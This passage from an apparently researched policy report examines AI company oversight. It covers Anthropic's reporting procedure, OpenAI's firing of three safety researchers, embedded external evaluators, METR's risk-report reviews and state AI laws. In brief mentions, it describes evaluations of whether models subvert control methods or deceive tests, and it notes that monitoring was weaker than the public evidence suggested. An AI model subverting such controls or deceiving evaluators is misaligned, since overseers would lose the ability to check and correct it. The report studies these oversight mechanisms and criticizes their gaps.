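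6. The board receives an update every quarter on all reports, including those that investigators did not substantiate. It hears promptly about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and Anthropic may also tell the public.

The quarterly updates are a valuable protection because a recipient can't hide an awkward report by deciding that it is unfounded. The change in the fourth step is also an improvement, since a president may have approved the same launch that the officer did.

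The chief executive shares the final decision on releases with the officer, but the Responsible Scaling Policy has no matching rule that sends complaints about the chief executive to a board member. The officer also has a conflict of interest, because the same person approves releases and receives reports that a release broke the rules. Jared Kaplan was the officer when AIWI reviewed the policy.

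Nobody outside the company can yet judge how well the procedure works. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance and has informally given METR some information about how often staff use the procedure. But it does not appear to publish regular figures on how many reports it received, how many it confirmed or what happened to the people who made them.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

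On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

OpenAI said an investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the policies or describe what each person had done.

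The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak, who was a contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face incident, said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

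In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) reports that Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error at OpenAI, and that she reported it within minutes. Koch's article is an opinion piece that criticizes OpenAI, so it is reliable evidence of what the researchers claim, but not of whether their claims are true.

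Both sides could be partly right. A company defending its models against theft needs strict rules on confidential information, and good intentions don't give an employee the right to ignore them. But an employee whose job is to inform an outside evaluator has to share some things the company would rather keep private. How far each side is right depends on what OpenAI had authorized the three researchers to share. Their messages and any written instructions they received would settle much of the dispute, but neither is public.

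Anthropic's reporting policy protects people who report a suspected breach, while the OpenAI dispute is about everyday contact with outsiders and, in Wang's case, access to an email. A good speak-up channel might therefore have protected none of the three. It would also be unfair to conclude that Anthropic treats its staff better by comparing its written promises with OpenAI's conduct. Anthropic's instructions on dealing with METR are a closer comparison. They encourage employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, and such an instruction makes it much harder for a company to object later that someone talked too freely.

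The dismissals may make other employees more guarded, whether or not OpenAI was justified. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A colleague who can't tell which message Korbak was dismissed for may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that effect without discussing individuals by publishing what staff may share with evaluators and who decides unclear cases.

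### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two weeks after the first reports of the dismissals, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which had less access and more limited rights to publish.

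OpenAI then reached pilot agreements with four organizations in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The details of METR's access to Anthropic come from the company's announcement and a Ukrainian report on it, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

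| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | A defined subject for each organization. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, and Transluce has a six-week project on site |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
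| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay |
| Right to discuss the limits | METR can describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

METR's broad access makes it more likely than OpenAI's assessors to notice something that nobody had thought to ask about, because those assessors will study important questions they agreed on with the company beforehand. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to subvert the methods OpenAI uses to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. An assessor with either assignment could easily miss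 an executive's decision to skip a safeguard on another project.

Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would offer "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and thought the pilot plausibly met the White House commitment, but not Altman's earlier and stronger one. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, so the company may still widen access.

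Both companies choose their own assessors, the arrangement that worked badly for Gujarat's pollution audits. Anthropic has moved slightly away from this for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on companies like it for income. The trustees are part of Anthropic's governance, but they are further from launch decisions than the executives.

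### What METR found

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October, five days after the announcement. The reviewers explain that they worked only from the internal version of the report. They had agreed to do the review before the new arrangement and had none of its access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

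The review is better evidence of what outsiders learn from an unredacted document. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

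METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold by then. The disagreement shows that evaluators with good access can reach a different conclusion from the company and publish it. It does not show a breach, because under Anthropic's policy the company determines whether its models have crossed the threshold for automated research.

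The public cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust.

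For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. This went beyond the narrow categories of redaction it had announced three weeks earlier, perhaps because the work began under different terms. METR's next few reports will be a better test of whether Anthropic keeps its redactions that narrow.

All three documents are about the dangers of models, so they are only indirect evidence of whether staff follow the rules. Anthropic's policy provides a more relevant check. About once a year, an outside organization reviews whether the company followed its main procedures. The review does not cover whether the resulting decisions were sensible, so it could miss the kind of drift Vaughan described.

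### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so some breaches of company policy could violate state law. These developers generally have 15 days to report an incident in which unauthorized access to a model or loss of control over it causes harm, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The required frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so the duty to follow them probably would not cover Meta's celebrity chatbots or the unauthorized edits to Grok.

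SB 53, as California passed it in 2025, also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These protections would probably not cover what a researcher told METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI.

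In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go further and require companies to monitor models during training and testing. The rule would address the testing exemption that left the Hugging Face agents without the company's usual monitors. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rule could benefit the public, but that the cost of complying could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

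New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The 72-hour deadline may influence conduct more than the fine, because executives would have little time to decide whether an incident needs reporting.

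Illinois is the first state to require large developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). How well the audits work will depend largely on who chooses the auditors, as it did in Gujarat.

### Matching the cases to the controls

The table lists the control judged most likely to have stopped or exposed each reported case. In the last four rows, leaders or official reviewers had approved the act, so a control that ends with their approval could not have stopped it. Two of the four, the content standards and Anthropic's new text, were changes to the rules, not breaches of them.

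| Case | Control that would probably have acted | Main weakness, or what outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Meta product leader's public chatbots | Review at 10,000 interactions, and an end date for the "test" | The parody carve-out would still have allowed the Swift bots |
| Edit to Grok, February 2025 | A second approval from someone who checks political instructions | The reviewers missed it the first time |
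| Edit to Grok, May 2025 | Software that blocks any change without a second approval | A senior leader could order staff to bypass it |
| Accidental update to Grok, July 2025 | Tests on hostile posts before release | The tests have to include the right kind of post |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, released without its safety report | A gate that keeps the model private until the report is out | Managers could call the release "experimental" |
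| GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed row | A ruling on the wording before the test results, from someone outside the launch team | Leaders could still accept the remaining risk |
| OpenAI employees' warnings about monitoring | A speak-up channel that reaches the board | The board would have to be willing to delay a launch |
| OpenAI's decision to continue after the June 2026 alert | An automatic pause unless staff show that the alert is false | OpenAI now has this rule, but only for the most severe alerts |
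| Anthropic's late and incomplete evaluations | Internal compliance review, which found them | It found them only afterwards |
| Meta's content standards on children | None, because legal, policy and engineering staff approved them | An outside audit of the text |
| Minors' access to Meta's AI companions | None, because Zuckerberg approved it, according to Reuters | Lawsuits and regulation |
| Grok's "politically incorrect" instruction | None, because xAI wanted it | Published prompts, which let outsiders see the change |
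| Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause alone | None, because the board approves changes to the policy | A law that sets a minimum the company can't rewrite |
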